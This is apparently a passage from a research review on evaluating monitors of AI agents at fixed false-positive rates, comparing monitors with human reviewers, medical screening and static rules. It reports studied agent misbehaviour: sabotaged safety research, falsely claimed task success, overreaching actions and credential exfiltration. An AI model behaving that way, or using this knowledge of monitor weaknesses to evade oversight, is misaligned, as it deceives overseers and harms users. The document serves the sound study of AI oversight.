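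Benchmarks also have too few harmless cases to test a strict false-positive budget. Even if a monitor raised no false alarms on the 1,505 harmless cases in *AutoMonitor-Bench*, the 95% upper bound on its false-positive rate would be 0.2%, four times the 0.05% budget in the earlier example. The bound would be about 6% for the 50 harmless cases in each part of Sun and colleagues' added test.

More cases wouldn't help if they were unrepresentative. Yang and colleagues kept a specification-gaming task only if they could find one clearly misbehaving response and one clearly harmless one. This makes the labels more reliable, but it probably removes many of the borderline cases that cause false alarms in ordinary work.

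If researchers keep the borderline cases, the labels become less certain. In *PreAct-Bench*, agreement between pairs of human annotators averaged 0.46, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Mistaken labels matter most at low false-positive rates. Suppose one in 200 transcripts labelled harmless is actually harmful. A perfect monitor would flag those transcripts, and its measured false-positive rate would be 0.5%, ten times the 0.05% budget.

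The hardest limit of these benchmarks is that they can't test a monitor on misbehaviour that nobody thought to plant. Yang and colleagues trained a small model on examples of unsafe code, and its miss rate on such code fell from 59% to zero, with a false-positive rate of 3%. A benchmark that contained only unsafe code would have made this monitor look nearly perfect, but it missed 86% of cases of specification gaming in code. When the model was trained on all their categories together, it still missed 70% of one set of specification-gaming cases, compared with 49% before any training.

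*Aligning Autoresearch* collects some of its cases of misbehaviour from real agents, which widens the range beyond what researchers can invent. But people still have to recognise a hack before they can label it. If they overlook one, the benchmark counts it as harmless, so a monitor that lets it pass is scored as correct and a monitor that flags it is scored as raising a false alarm.

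## Comparisons with human reviewers

The alternative to many monitors is a person, such as a user who approves each command or an auditor who reads transcripts. A fair comparison needs the catch rate and false-positive rate of both the monitor and the people, measured on the same cases, but developers often don't publish all four rates.

### How to draw an operating curve for a person

A record of someone's yes-or-no decisions gives one operating point, and it gives even that only if some of the cases were harmless. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which concerns tests of how well people check AI-assisted work, warns that a test scoring only hits rewards suspicion. It recommends mixing true but surprising statements in with the errors and counting how many of them people wrongly change. Two numbers then describe the person. One is d′, the separation between the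 two kinds of case. The other is the criterion, or readiness to flag:

c = −½ [z(catch rate) + z(false-positive rate)]

A criterion of zero means the person misses harmful cases as often as they flag harmless ones. A positive criterion means they are reluctant to flag.

To get a whole curve, researchers can ask for a confidence rating with each decision. Suppose a reviewer rates 100 harmful and 100 harmless cases on a four-step scale:

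| Rating | Harmful cases | Harmless cases | Catch rate if this rating or higher counts as a flag | False-positive rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Certainly harmful | 40 | 2 | 40% | 2% |
| Probably harmful | 30 | 10 | 70% | 12% |
| Probably harmless | 20 | 28 | 90% | 40% |
| Certainly harmless | 10 | 60 | 100% | 100% |

An evaluator can use the ratings like a monitor's suspicion scores and move the cutoff after collecting them. The other method is to change the instructions between sessions, for example by telling people to refuse only when they are sure in one session and whenever they have any doubt in another. Each session gives one point on the operating curve. This method is slower, but it records what people do rather than what they say about their confidence.

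Reviewers' confidence can be a poor guide to their performance. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw AI agents on several tasks. Their ability to detect defects varied a lot from task to task, but their confidence stayed about the same. If reviewers are equally sure about work they checked well and work they checked badly, moving the cutoff on their ratings won't separate the two.

Pooling ratings from many people adds another problem, since one person may answer 40% when they are as suspicious as someone who answers 60%. As a result, the pooled curve can be lower than every individual's curve.

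### The 1,053-tester study

In the test from Anthropic's August 2026 announcement, auto mode blocked 937 of 1,053 dangerous commands. That test is also the largest comparison of people with a monitor of AI agents. Each of 1,053 professional testers saw one of the commands in a permission prompt, partway through what they knew only as a coding study. They worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects, and they knew they were being evaluated but not on what. The research vendor recorded whether each tester approved the command, which never ran.

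The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%, compared with auto mode's 89%. Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester approved and that testers refused only 6 that auto mode allowed, which is enough to fill in the whole table:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
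| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

With a split of 800 to 6, chance can't explain the difference in catch rates. The testers also got worse during a session, refusing about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat.

The announcement gives no false-positive rate for the testers either, so it can't show why they got worse. They may have lost the ability to tell dangerous commands from safe ones, or they may have become less willing to refuse any command, in which case they would also have refused fewer harmless ones.

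### Filling the gap with other figures

Anthropic reports that users reject 3% of permission prompts in Claude Code, and that auto mode had a false-positive rate of 0.4% in an earlier test on employees' traffic.

Nearly all prompts are for harmless commands, so users can't be refusing much more than 3% of the harmless ones. The testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, and if they behaved like users, their false-positive rate was about 3%. Auto mode caught 89% with a false-positive rate of 0.4%. It would then be better on both measures, so the comparison wouldn't require matching the false-positive rates.

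The conclusion holds even if the 3% figure is off by a fair amount. If the testers refused fewer than 0.4% of harmless commands, auto mode would no longer be better on both rates. But a developer could still match the testers' 13.6% catch rate, with a false-positive rate of 0.06%, by acting on a random 15% of auto mode's blocks. The testers would do better than auto mode at that catch rate only if they refused fewer than about one harmless command in 1,600.

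The 0.4% is the weaker of the two numbers, because it comes from an earlier version of the classifier. The equal-spread normal model shows how wrong it would have to be. For each false-positive rate the testers might have had, the table gives the rate at which auto mode would be no better than they were at telling dangerous commands from harmless ones:

| Testers' false-positive rate | Auto mode's false-positive rate for equal d′ |
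| --- | --- |
| 3% | 67% |
| 1% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 22% |
| 0.01% | 8% |

A classifier that blocked 8% of harmless commands would be very annoying to use, and users would have noticed. So auto mode probably dominates the testers. This is an inference, because the numbers come from different people, commands and dates. The 3% also includes refusals unrelated to danger, such as when a user prefers another approach. Anthropic's earlier post put the share of rejected prompts at 7%, so the figure isn't stable.

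### Habitual clicking and careful review

The testers had little reason to read closely, because the projects weren't theirs and most of the prompts were presumably routine. Anthropic presents the result as a comparison with a typical user clicking through prompts, and there is good evidence that many users do this. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31 the prompt showed a command but not its effect. A prompt to run a setup script, for example, looks routine whatever the script contains.

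Many Claude Code users have also removed the permission prompts. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses them, and nearly half of command-line users have rules that allow almost any command. Auto mode doesn't have to be very good to be better than no reviewer.

Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of permission prompts, and takes this as a sign that people examine plans more closely. That may be true, but a plan also gives people more to disagree with as a matter of taste, so the 39% isn't a catch rate. In its earlier post, Anthropic wrote that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who approves every action carefully. The tester study didn't test such people, so it doesn't contradict this.

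A smaller study comes closer. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, had 80 volunteers approve or deny 12 agent actions each, half of them harmful. Many of the harmful actions looked fine in isolation but completed something the user had forbidden, such as sending an auditor a file that an earlier step had filled with confidential data. The researchers assigned each volunteer to one of four kinds of prompt. Because half the cases were harmless, each kind has an operating point:

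| What the prompt showed | Catch rate | False-positive rate | Median time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short description of the action | 45% | 8.3% | 16 s |
| Exact details of the action | 57% | 10.0% | 23 s |
| Details, the user's original limits and a log of earlier events | 68% | 12.5% | 39 s |
| The same facts, arranged around the action's overall effect | 76% | 14.2% | 33 s |

The catch rate rose by 31 points from the first row to the last, but people also refused more harmless actions. Under the normal model, someone with the last prompt's d′ would catch about 65% of unsafe actions at the first prompt's false-positive rate. Around 20 of the 31 points therefore come from better discrimination and the rest from a greater readiness to refuse. Hossain and colleagues reported both rates for this reason. The difference between the last two rows could be chance, since the 95% interval for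 the adjusted difference runs from 20 points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more.

Even with the most basic prompt, these volunteers caught 45% of harmful actions, more than three times the testers' rate. They knew that reviewing was their job, they made only 12 decisions after two practice ones, and half the cases were harmful. Each of these conditions probably helped, but the two groups also saw different harmful actions, and it isn't possible to say how much each difference contributed. Reviewers who see one dangerous action in a thousand may do far worse.

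Hossain and colleagues also tested the monitor that supplied the evidence for the last kind of prompt. It flagged 89% of 120 harmful actions and 4% of 120 harmless ones. People did worse on both rates with every kind of prompt. But the monitor was tested on a separate set of scripted cases, and it had a complete, trusted record of the agent's actions.

### What would settle it

Anthropic could answer most of the question with a small change to its study design. Some testers saw more than 50 ordinary prompts before the dangerous one. The share of ordinary prompts they refused would give their false-positive rate, and running auto mode on the same prompts would give its rate.

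Ordinary prompts are easy to approve, however, so the test should also include hard negatives. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark that gives each of 102 dangerous tasks a "safe twin" with the same request and command. Only the code that the command runs is different, so blocking a twin is always a false positive. When they ran auto mode's software on these tasks with a different company's model as the classifier, it blocked 3.9% of the twins. This result doesn't fill the gap in the tester study, because the model and the commands were both different. Neither a person nor a classifier can tell a dangerous task from its safe twin by the text of the prompt alone, so a study of human approval would need harmless commands that resemble dangerous ones but differ in something the prompt shows.

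The testers should also rate their confidence, so that researchers can find their catch rate at auto mode's false-positive rate. A second group, told to check every command and given enough time to do it, would show how much of the 13.6% was due to habit. If careful reviewers caught 90% at a 0.4% false-positive rate, the case for auto mode would rest on saving effort rather than catching more.

### Auditing research for sabotage

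Some monitoring is hard for people even when they take their time. Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, tested whether people can tell honest AI safety research from deliberately corrupted research. The worry is that a misaligned AI system doing such research could steer it to false conclusions. Current models can't do all of this work alone, so a human researcher introduced the sabotage.

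The researcher worked on ten new research questions and produced 22 complete records, 10 honest and 12 sabotaged. Twenty-five auditors with varying experience did 104 audits, 55 of them on sabotaged records. Auditors had 90 minutes of working time per record and could see the code, logs and final report. They could also use AI assistants, rerun experiments and read two audits that an AI model had already written. They knew that about half the records were sabotaged.

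After 30, 60 and 90 minutes, each auditor gave a probability from 0 to 100% that the record was sabotaged. These are confidence ratings, so they produce an operating curve. The table adds the precision that each final operating point would have if only 1% of research were sabotaged:

| Flag if the probability is at least | Catch rate | False-positive rate | Precision at 1% prevalence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
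| 54% | 51% | 31% | 1.6% |
| 50% | 55% | 35% | 1.6% |
| 30% | 82% | 73% | 1.1% |

Picking records at random would give a precision of 1%, so the audits would add very little. The final AUROC was 0.59, with a 95% interval from 0.37 to 0.77, which includes 0.5, the score expected from guessing. The increase from 0.51 at 30 minutes could also be due to chance. By one common measure of error, the auditors' probabilities were slightly worse than answering 50% every time.

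Nine AI models also audited the same records. GPT-6 Astra had an AUROC of 0.74 and Claude Fable 5.1 had one of 0.73. For both, the 95% interval for the difference from the human auditors includes zero, so the models are probably better but may not be. The conditions mostly favoured the people, who, unlike the AI auditors, could run experiments and learned the right answer after each audit. But the two models were newer than any the human auditors could use. The human auditors also had AI help, so the result is little evidence of how well people would do alone.

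Neither AUROC is good enough for routine use. In the normal model, an AUROC of 0.74 corresponds to a catch rate of about 8% at a 1% false-positive rate, and an AUROC of 0.59 to about 2%. The study is too small to check this directly, because with only ten honest records, even an auditor with no false alarms could have a true false-positive rate as high as 26%.

Shenoy and colleagues also scored whether auditors found the specific flaw. People fully identified 17% of the planted flaws, and the three best models between 26% and 32%, though these differences are also uncertain. Each human auditor could submit five guesses per record. A correct guess earned credit regardless of the auditor's confidence in it, and wrong guesses were not penalized. The score therefore measures catches but not false positives, and a team that had to investigate every guess would find the auditors less useful than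 it would expect from the 17% figure. Pooling has the same problem. Taking the best answer from two people's audits raised their average score, which gives half credit for partial answers, from 22% to 34%, but someone would still have to work out which answers were right.

All the sabotage came from one person working on ten questions, so Shenoy and colleagues treat the results as a calibration point rather than an estimate of how detectable sabotage is in general.

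### A model from medicine

Like AI monitoring, breast screening is hard to evaluate because harmful cases are rare, false alarms are burdensome and missed cases stay hidden. A large randomised trial, MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), deals with all three problems. It randomly assigned nearly 106,000 Swedish women to standard or AI-supported screening. In standard screening, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, software used a risk score to assign each mammogram to one or two radiologists and marked suspicious areas for them.

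Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, published the final results in *The Lancet*. The table combines them with the detection rates given in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper:

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Catch rate (95% interval) | 80.5% (76.4–84.2%) | 73.8% (68.9–78.3%) |
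| False-positive rate | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The two groups' catch rates are directly comparable because their false-positive rates were equal, though nobody had set them to match. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women also found a false-positive rate of 1.5% in both groups. AI-supported reading caught more cancers, and radiologists had 44% less reading.

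The trial could measure a catch rate because the researchers waited for missed cancers to appear as interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years. A developer could similarly follow up transcripts that its monitor had passed and record any harm discovered later, although sabotage may never be discovered.

Interval cancers were 12% less common with AI support, but the difference could be due to chance (95% interval from 35% fewer to 18% more). Most of the gain in the catch rate comes from the extra cancers found at screening. If some of those would never have caused harm, the catch rate overstates the benefit of AI support. The expert panel thinks the benefit is probably real, because most of the extra cancers were small but invasive.

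A false-positive rate of 1.5% is low enough for screening to work at a low prevalence. About eight in 1,000 women in the AI-supported group had a known cancer. Per 1,000 women, screening found 6.4 cancers and raised about 15 false alarms, so its precision was about 30%. The sabotage auditors would have had a precision of 1.6% at a slightly higher prevalence.

Two other mammography studies compared AI alone with a single radiologist. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* set the AI's threshold to give the same false-positive rate as the first radiologist to read the images, 2.4%. At that rate, the AI and the radiologist caught nearly the same share of cancers (68.3% and 68.6%).

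In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Google's system caught 54.1% of cancers and the first reader caught 43.7%, but the system also had a higher false-positive rate, 5.7% compared with 4.8%. The study counted a difference within a 5% margin as no worse. If that means five percentage points, the AI could have had twice the radiologist's false-positive rate and still passed. The AI also passes the stricter test of comparing catch rates at the same false-positive rate. Discarding its alerts at random until its false-positive rate fell to 4.8% would still leave a catch rate of about 46%, and the normal model gives 51%. However, when the researchers installed the system at 12 sites, the images differed enough from the earlier ones that they needed to recalibrate the threshold.

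Human thresholds also vary between settings. In one test of radiologists described in *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, the false-positive rate without AI was 23%, about fifteen times the rate in MASAI. The test cases were different and probably harder, and false alarms in a test don't lead to further examinations. An operating point from a laboratory study can therefore poorly predict how the same kind of reviewer behaves at work.

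### People and monitors together

MASAI tested people working with AI, and most companies also review flagged transcripts this way. No comparable trial seems to exist for monitors of AI agents, but some smaller results show what such a trial might find.

In the tester study, refusing a command whenever either the tester or auto mode objected would have caught 943 of 1,053 commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for auto mode alone. If the testers refused 3% of harmless commands, the false-positive rate could rise from 0.4% to as much as 3.4%, and an increase that large would outweigh the 0.6-point gain in catches. The testers caught only 5% of the commands that auto mode missed, where help was most needed, compared with 15% of those it blocked.

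People can also undo a monitor's correct decisions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group of 34 approved or denied every action. For another group of 44, a language model approved some actions and sent the rest to the person.

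| | Overreaching actions blocked | Required actions blocked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Person decides everything | 60% | 5.9% |
| Model alone, if its alerts had been final | 100% (7 of 7) | 27% (3 of 11) |
| Model screens, then person decides | 54% | 3.1% |

The model flagged every overreaching action, but people then approved 46% of them. They also approved most of the required actions it had flagged. Judged by blocks alone, screening looks slightly worse than asking people about everything, but it also stopped fewer required actions. Under the normal model, the screened group would do slightly better at a matched rate, though the groups are too small to be sure. Some of the "misses" are also debatable. More than 80% of people in both groups approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight, and users are entitled to decide that they want something they didn't ask for.

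Research on combining human and AI judgement has had mixed results. *READY or Not* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which combinations of people and AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), combining human and AI judgements gained only 0.4 percentage points over AI alone, partly because people were right and the AI wrong on just 8.9% of items. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) had more success on a fact-checking task by using confidence to decide whether the person's or the AI's rating should count. But *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) found that its methods couldn't reliably identify cases where human judgement was better, and that people with AI help made errors more like the AI's.

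Overall scores like these can hide a change of threshold. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) is more useful because it measures both kinds of error. People who checked court filings with an AI assistant generally had higher precision than people without one, with no evidence of a lower catch rate, and took over 25% less time.

The research most similar to judging monitors at a fixed false-positive rate is on face recognition. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026), people checked matches proposed by commercial software set to several fixed false-match rates. They caught many of the software's errors, but less than half as many at the strictest setting (one false match per 100,000 comparisons) as at looser settings. The false matches that pass a stricter threshold are more convincing, so people find them harder to spot.

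Human reviewers may dismiss a smaller share of a monitor's false alerts when its threshold is stricter, because the remaining alerts are harder to judge. Suppose reviewers correctly dismiss 80% of false alerts when the monitor's false-positive rate is 1%, so that 0.2% of harmless cases remain flagged. If the developer lowers the monitor's rate to 0.1% and reviewers still dismiss 80%, 0.02% will remain flagged. If they can dismiss only 40% of the harder alerts, 0.06% will remain, three times as many. A developer therefore has to measure the false-positive rate of the monitor and its reviewers together, at the threshold it intends to use.

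## Comparisons with fixed rules and simple classifiers

The alternative to a new monitor is often a static baseline, which applies the same procedure to every case and takes very little compute to run. It may be a keyword list, a set of patterns that match dangerous commands, or a small classifier trained on labelled examples. For code, it may be a static analyser, which searches source code for known kinds of flaw without running it.

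Most rules have only one operating point, so a fair test sets the new monitor to the rule's false-positive rate. An evaluator should also compare both with random flagging, which flags the same share of harmful cases as harmless ones.

### A rule little better than random flagging

*StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) compared rules with language-model judges on runs of coding agents. Language models wrote the runs, using patterns from real incidents. In each harmful run, the agent starts an ordinary task and then does something unauthorised, such as sending out credentials or installing a backdoor. The monitor reads one step at a time, and a run counts as flagged if the monitor flags any step. The main test has 108 harmful runs and 108 harmless ones.

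The table adds each monitor's precision at the paper's own prevalence of 8.1% and at 0.1%.

| Monitor | Catch rate | False-positive rate | Precision at 8.1% | Precision at 0.1% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 847 pattern rules | 86.1% | 77.8% | 9% | 0.1% |
| 23 kinds of constraint | 24.1% | 25.0% | 8% | 0.1% |
| Pattern rules, then judge if unsure | 75.9% | 44.4% | 13% | 0.2% |
| Judge (GPT-4.1-mini) | 95.4% | 5.6% | 60% | 1.7% |
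| Judge (o4-mini) | 88% | 0.9% | 90% | 9% |

The pattern rules catch 86% of harmful runs, but flagging 78% of runs at random would catch 78% of the harmful ones. The difference is nine runs out of 108, which could be due to chance. The constraints do no better than random flagging.

Both judges caught a larger share of harmful runs than the pattern rules and had lower false-positive rates. The pattern rules would catch only about 10% of harmful runs if matched to GPT-4.1-mini's false-positive rate of 5.6%, assuming the equal-spread normal model.

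Many of the rules' catches were also accidental. On average, their first alert came five steps before the agent did anything wrong. Only 23% of their catches came at the harmful step or within three steps after it, compared with 24% for a monitor that flags a random step and 89% for the GPT-4.1-mini judge. Multiplying these percentages by the catch rates shows that the rules caught about 20% of harmful runs in time and the judge about 85%.

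The judge's 60% precision depends on the 8.1% prevalence, which comes from a larger set of runs that the researchers assembled. If one run in 1,000 were harmful, fewer than 2% of the judge's alerts would be correct. The o4-mini judge looks much better, but its false-positive rate is based on a single false alarm in 108 runs. The true false-positive rate could be as high as 5%, which would also put its precision under 2% at 0.1% prevalence.

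The results also depend heavily on the test cases. On a second set of 1,278 runs, the false-positive rates reversed order, with the pattern rules flagging 18.6% of harmless runs and the GPT-4.1-mini judge flagging 36.4%. Felicia and colleagues trust the smaller first set more because they had developed the rules on the same templates that produced the second. They say this made the second set's harmless runs artificially easy for the rules and hard for the judge. That explanation covers only the harmless runs, but the judge's catch rate also fell, from 95% to 62%. With the second set's rates, the judge's precision at 8.1% prevalence would be 13% instead of 60%.

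Felicia and colleagues tested one set of patterns at one setting, which is too little evidence for their conclusion that pattern-based monitors as a class are unsuited to watching agents in real time. Their rule system gives each step a confidence value, which the combined monitor uses to decide when to consult the judge. They could have used the same values to raise the rules' threshold, or dropped the patterns that most often matched harmless work.

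The combined monitor had higher false positive and miss rates than the judge alone because the rules could flag or clear a step without sending it to the judge. They raised final alerts on some harmless steps and cleared some harmful ones. In a pipeline like auto mode's, the first stage can also clear harmful steps, but it can't raise a final alert.

A language model's catch rate can also reflect only how often it flags runs, whether or not they contain faults. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) planted faults in correct runs of a simulated support desk. A judge that saw only the customer's request and the final reply flagged between 34% and 76% of runs with four kinds of fault. None of those faults changed the reply, so the judge saw the same text as in the original correct runs, and its catch rate was its false-positive rate on those runs. When told to check each step, the same model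 flagged every fault of those four kinds and none of 100 correct runs.

### Simple classifiers that beat language models

Simple monitors can also win by a wide margin. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* studies false success, where an agent reports that it has finished a task but the system's records show otherwise. For example, an airline agent might say it has processed a refund when no refund exists. On tau2-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, 616 of 9,876 runs were false successes.

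Five language models judged whether the agent had completed its task, under several sets of instructions. None had an AUROC above 0.65 for telling false successes from real ones, even when given the full task specification. The judges tended to accept a confident closing message as evidence of success. Classifiers that used only the frequencies of words and word pairs had AUROCs of about 0.83 on tasks that weren't in their training data.

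In a second benchmark, AppWorld, agents operate simulated apps and the classifier reads the sequence of calls they make. The best judge reached 0.54 and the best classifier 0.95. However, every run had failed, so the monitors only had to separate agents that claimed success from agents that admitted failure. In use, a monitor would have to separate false claims of success from true ones, which may be harder.

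The paper also compares the monitors at equal review effort on tau2-bench, and reports that the classifier finds four to eight times as many false successes as the best judge. But the two figures in this ratio come from different mixes of cases: about 7% of the classifier's cases were false successes, compared with nearly half of the judge's. Even a perfect judge that flagged 10% of the judge's cases could find only about a fifth of the false successes among them.

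The reported precision and the two mixes are enough to work out approximate false-positive rates:

| Share of runs flagged | Classifier: catch rate | Classifier: false-positive rate | Judge: catch rate | Judge: false-positive rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 51% | 1.5% | 6% | 4% |
| 10% | 72% | 5% | 13% | 8% |
| 20% | 89% | 15% | 25% | 17% |

The classifier is better on both rates in every row, so the conclusion still holds. Its lead may be larger than reported, since at a false-positive rate of 4% the classifier would catch at least 51% and the judge catches 6%. The correction matters more for precision. When each monitor flags 10% of runs, the paper reports a precision of 58% for the judge and 50% for the classifier. On the same mix of runs as the classifier, the judge's precision would be about 11%.

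The comparison is also unequal because the classifiers had trained on labelled runs from the same benchmark and the judges had not. A small language model, DeBERTa, trained on the same data did about as well as the word counts (0.83), so the classifiers' advantage seems to come from the labelled examples. When the classifiers trained on airline tasks and judged retail ones, or the reverse, their AUROCs fell to between 0.66 and 0.70, only slightly above the best judge's 0.64. With 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain, the simplest classifier recovered to 0.83.

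These results support using a simple classifier when a company can label a few hundred of its own runs. They are weaker evidence about language models in general, because the judges included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which are well behind current models.

### An early standard from code security

Researchers who look for vulnerable code faced the same problem before AI agents were common. Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, introduced a dataset called PrimeVul with 6,968 vulnerable functions and 228,800 harmless ones. They also proposed a measure, the Vulnerability Detection Score:

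score = miss rate at a false-positive rate of at most r

The measure compares every detector at the same maximum false-positive rate, r, and a lower score is better. With r set to 0.5%, each detector could raise up to about 126 false alarms on the 25,216 harmless functions in the test set.

The table shows how five models did on BigVul, an older dataset with many wrong labels, and on PrimeVul. Each model trained on the dataset it was tested on.

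| Model | F1 on BigVul | Miss rate on BigVul at the 0.5% cap | Miss rate on PrimeVul at the 0.5% cap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CodeT5 | 64.9% | 77.3% | 89.9% |
| CodeBERT | 62.9% | 81.8% | 88.8% |
| UniXcoder | 65.5% | 62.3% | 89.2% |
| StarCoder2 | 68.3% | 69.1% | 89.6% |
| CodeGen2.5 | 67.3% | 61.7% | 91.5% |

CodeT5 and UniXcoder have almost the same F1 on BigVul, but at the cap UniXcoder catches 38% of vulnerabilities and CodeT5 catches 23%. StarCoder2 has the best F1 but the third-best miss rate. On PrimeVul, where the labels are more accurate and the test functions are newer than the training ones, every model misses about nine in ten vulnerabilities.

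The 0.5% cap won't suit every user. In a codebase with 100,000 harmless functions, it would permit 500 false alarms, which may be acceptable for a yearly audit but not for a check that runs every night.

PrimeVul also pairs vulnerable functions with their patched versions, which make good hard negatives. Many later papers test only on these pairs. *Retrieve, Reproduce, Reveal* (2026) uses them to compare detection systems, and *Three Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) tests on 435 pairs. With 435 harmless functions, a 0.5% cap on false alarms allows only two, so the miss rate at the cap would be very noisy.

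On a balanced sample from PrimeVul, flagging everything gives an F1 of 66.7%. Two older methods tested in *ANVIL* (2024) did this, and the paper's new method scored only 67.6%.

Weissberg, Pirch and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Vulnerability Discovery through the Lens of Code Metrics*, tested a much simpler baseline on PrimeVul, a classifier trained on 23 basic measurements of each function, such as its number of loops. Its F1 was 20.3%, compared with 20.7% for the best of five trained language models. A classifier that used only the number of local variables had over 90% of the full classifier's F1. GPT-4o, which was not trained for the task, scored 5.3%, barely above the 4.4% for random guessing.

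The models are old, and today's may do far better. The baseline was still useful because it showed how little the trained models had learned. When real edits changed a function's size and complexity measurements, the predictions of the three smaller models tended to change too, which suggests that these models relied partly on those measurements.

Weissberg and colleagues also gave static analysers an adjustable threshold. They computed a weighted sum of each function's warnings and errors, then flagged functions whose sum was high enough. The method's best F1 was 14.2%. An evaluator could use the same sums to draw an analyser's operating curve and find its catch rate at any false-positive budget.

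### Language models against static analysers

Comparisons of language models with static analysers usually report precision and the catch rate, because a scanner can report a flaw on any line, which leaves no obvious number of harmless cases for calculating a false alarm rate. An evaluator can still compare two scanners by counting their catches and false alerts on the same code.

Pellew and Raza (2026), in *RealVuln*, ran 15 scanners on 26 small Python applications with 676 known vulnerabilities. The counts below follow from the reported rates:

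| Scanner | Catch rate | Precision | Catches | False alerts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Semgrep (rules) | 17.5% | 20.5% | 118 | about 460 |
| Snyk Code (rules and data flow) | 16.7% | 28.2% | 113 | about 290 |
| SonarQube (rules) | 6.5% | 61.1% | 44 | about 28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.8% | 78.5% | 337 | about 92 |
| Grok 4.20 | 26.3% | 92.7% | 178 | about 14 |

Sonnet has more catches and fewer false alerts than Semgrep or Snyk. It also has higher precision than SonarQube but raises three times as many false alerts, so precision alone doesn't show which is better. Grok, another language model, beats SonarQube on both measures, with four times as many catches and half as many false alerts.

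Several features of the test favour the language models. The static analysers ran with default settings, and tuned rules might do better. The applications are public teaching projects, so the models may have seen them in training. The authors also sell a scanner. It ranks first under their preferred score, which weights recall nine times as heavily as precision, but sixth under F1. Still, the large gap between Sonnet and Semgrep would be hard to explain by settings alone.

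An earlier test found a less clear-cut advantage. Gnieciak and Szandala (2025), in *Large Language Models Versus Static Code Analysis Tools*, planted 63 vulnerabilities in ten small C# projects. Three language models had average F1 scores of 0.75 to 0.80, compared with 0.26 to 0.55 for three static analysers. The models led because they caught more vulnerabilities, but one of them, DeepSeek V3, had the highest share of false positives of all six tools. Part of its lead could therefore come from flagging code more readily. The projects were also tiny, with about six vulnerabilities each, so flagging freely lowers a tool's F1 score less than it would in ordinary code.

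The choice of reference can also guarantee that the baseline wins. *Can Open-Source LLM Agents Replace Static Application Security Testing Tools?* (Yohn, Flancher and colleagues, 2026) compared three small language models with Bandit, a static analyser for Python. The paper defined a model's recall as the share of Bandit's more serious findings that the model also reported, so Bandit's recall was 100% regardless of what it missed. The models reported a few plausible flaws that Bandit hadn't, but they got no credit for them.

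The models' recall never exceeded 25%, but that figure measures agreement with Bandit on only 41 findings. One of the three projects had no such findings, yet the paper lists each model's recall there as zero. The models may well have been poor anyway, since they often invented the location of a flaw.

### Giving both monitors the same advantages

Even when monitors are compared at the same false-positive rate, the comparison can favour the one that sees more of each case. *ProbeID* (2026) tests ways to recognise a trusted software tool from its responses to test queries. Its simple distance rule read complete responses, while a language-model judge at first saw only 200 characters of each. When the rule and a larger judge read the same shortened responses, they were almost equally accurate with eight queries, at 95.1% for the rule and 95.0% for the judge.

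Training data can have the same effect. *D²-Monitor* (2026) compares a small monitor that reads a model's activations with Llama Guard, a released safety classifier. After training on the same data, Llama Guard matched the small monitor on cases like those in the training data. The small monitor's remaining advantage on those cases was that it needed less compute, as Llama Guard had over 2,000 times as many parameters.

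*Agent Safety From Within* (2026) found that several safety classifiers, when used with their released decision rules, flagged too much on some benchmarks and too little on others. It therefore reports each classifier twice, once with its released rule and once with a threshold chosen on separate data from the same benchmark. The first result shows what a user gets without tuning, and the second is a fairer test of how well the classifier separates safe cases from unsafe ones. A developer who tunes a new monitor's threshold but leaves the old monitor at its default can't tell how much of the improvement came from tuning.

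### When a simple monitor should win

A fixed rule should outperform a language model when someone can write down exactly what counts as harmful and the monitor has the data to check for it. In a test of simulated data leaks in *The Oversight Gap*, a 20-line program that checked whether items belonged to a given set was right every time. Nine language models averaged 60.9%, where guessing would score 50%. Telling the models what to check closed 61% of the gap between them and the program, which would bring them to about 85%. A company that knows which passwords or customer records must never leave its systems should check for them with a program.

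Fixed rules do worse than language models when the harm depends on context. In Pellew and Raza's tests, language models caught 95% of SQL injection flaws, which let an attacker insert commands into a database query, while static analysers caught 32%. The analysers were competitive only on flaws with a recognisable form, such as passwords written directly into code.

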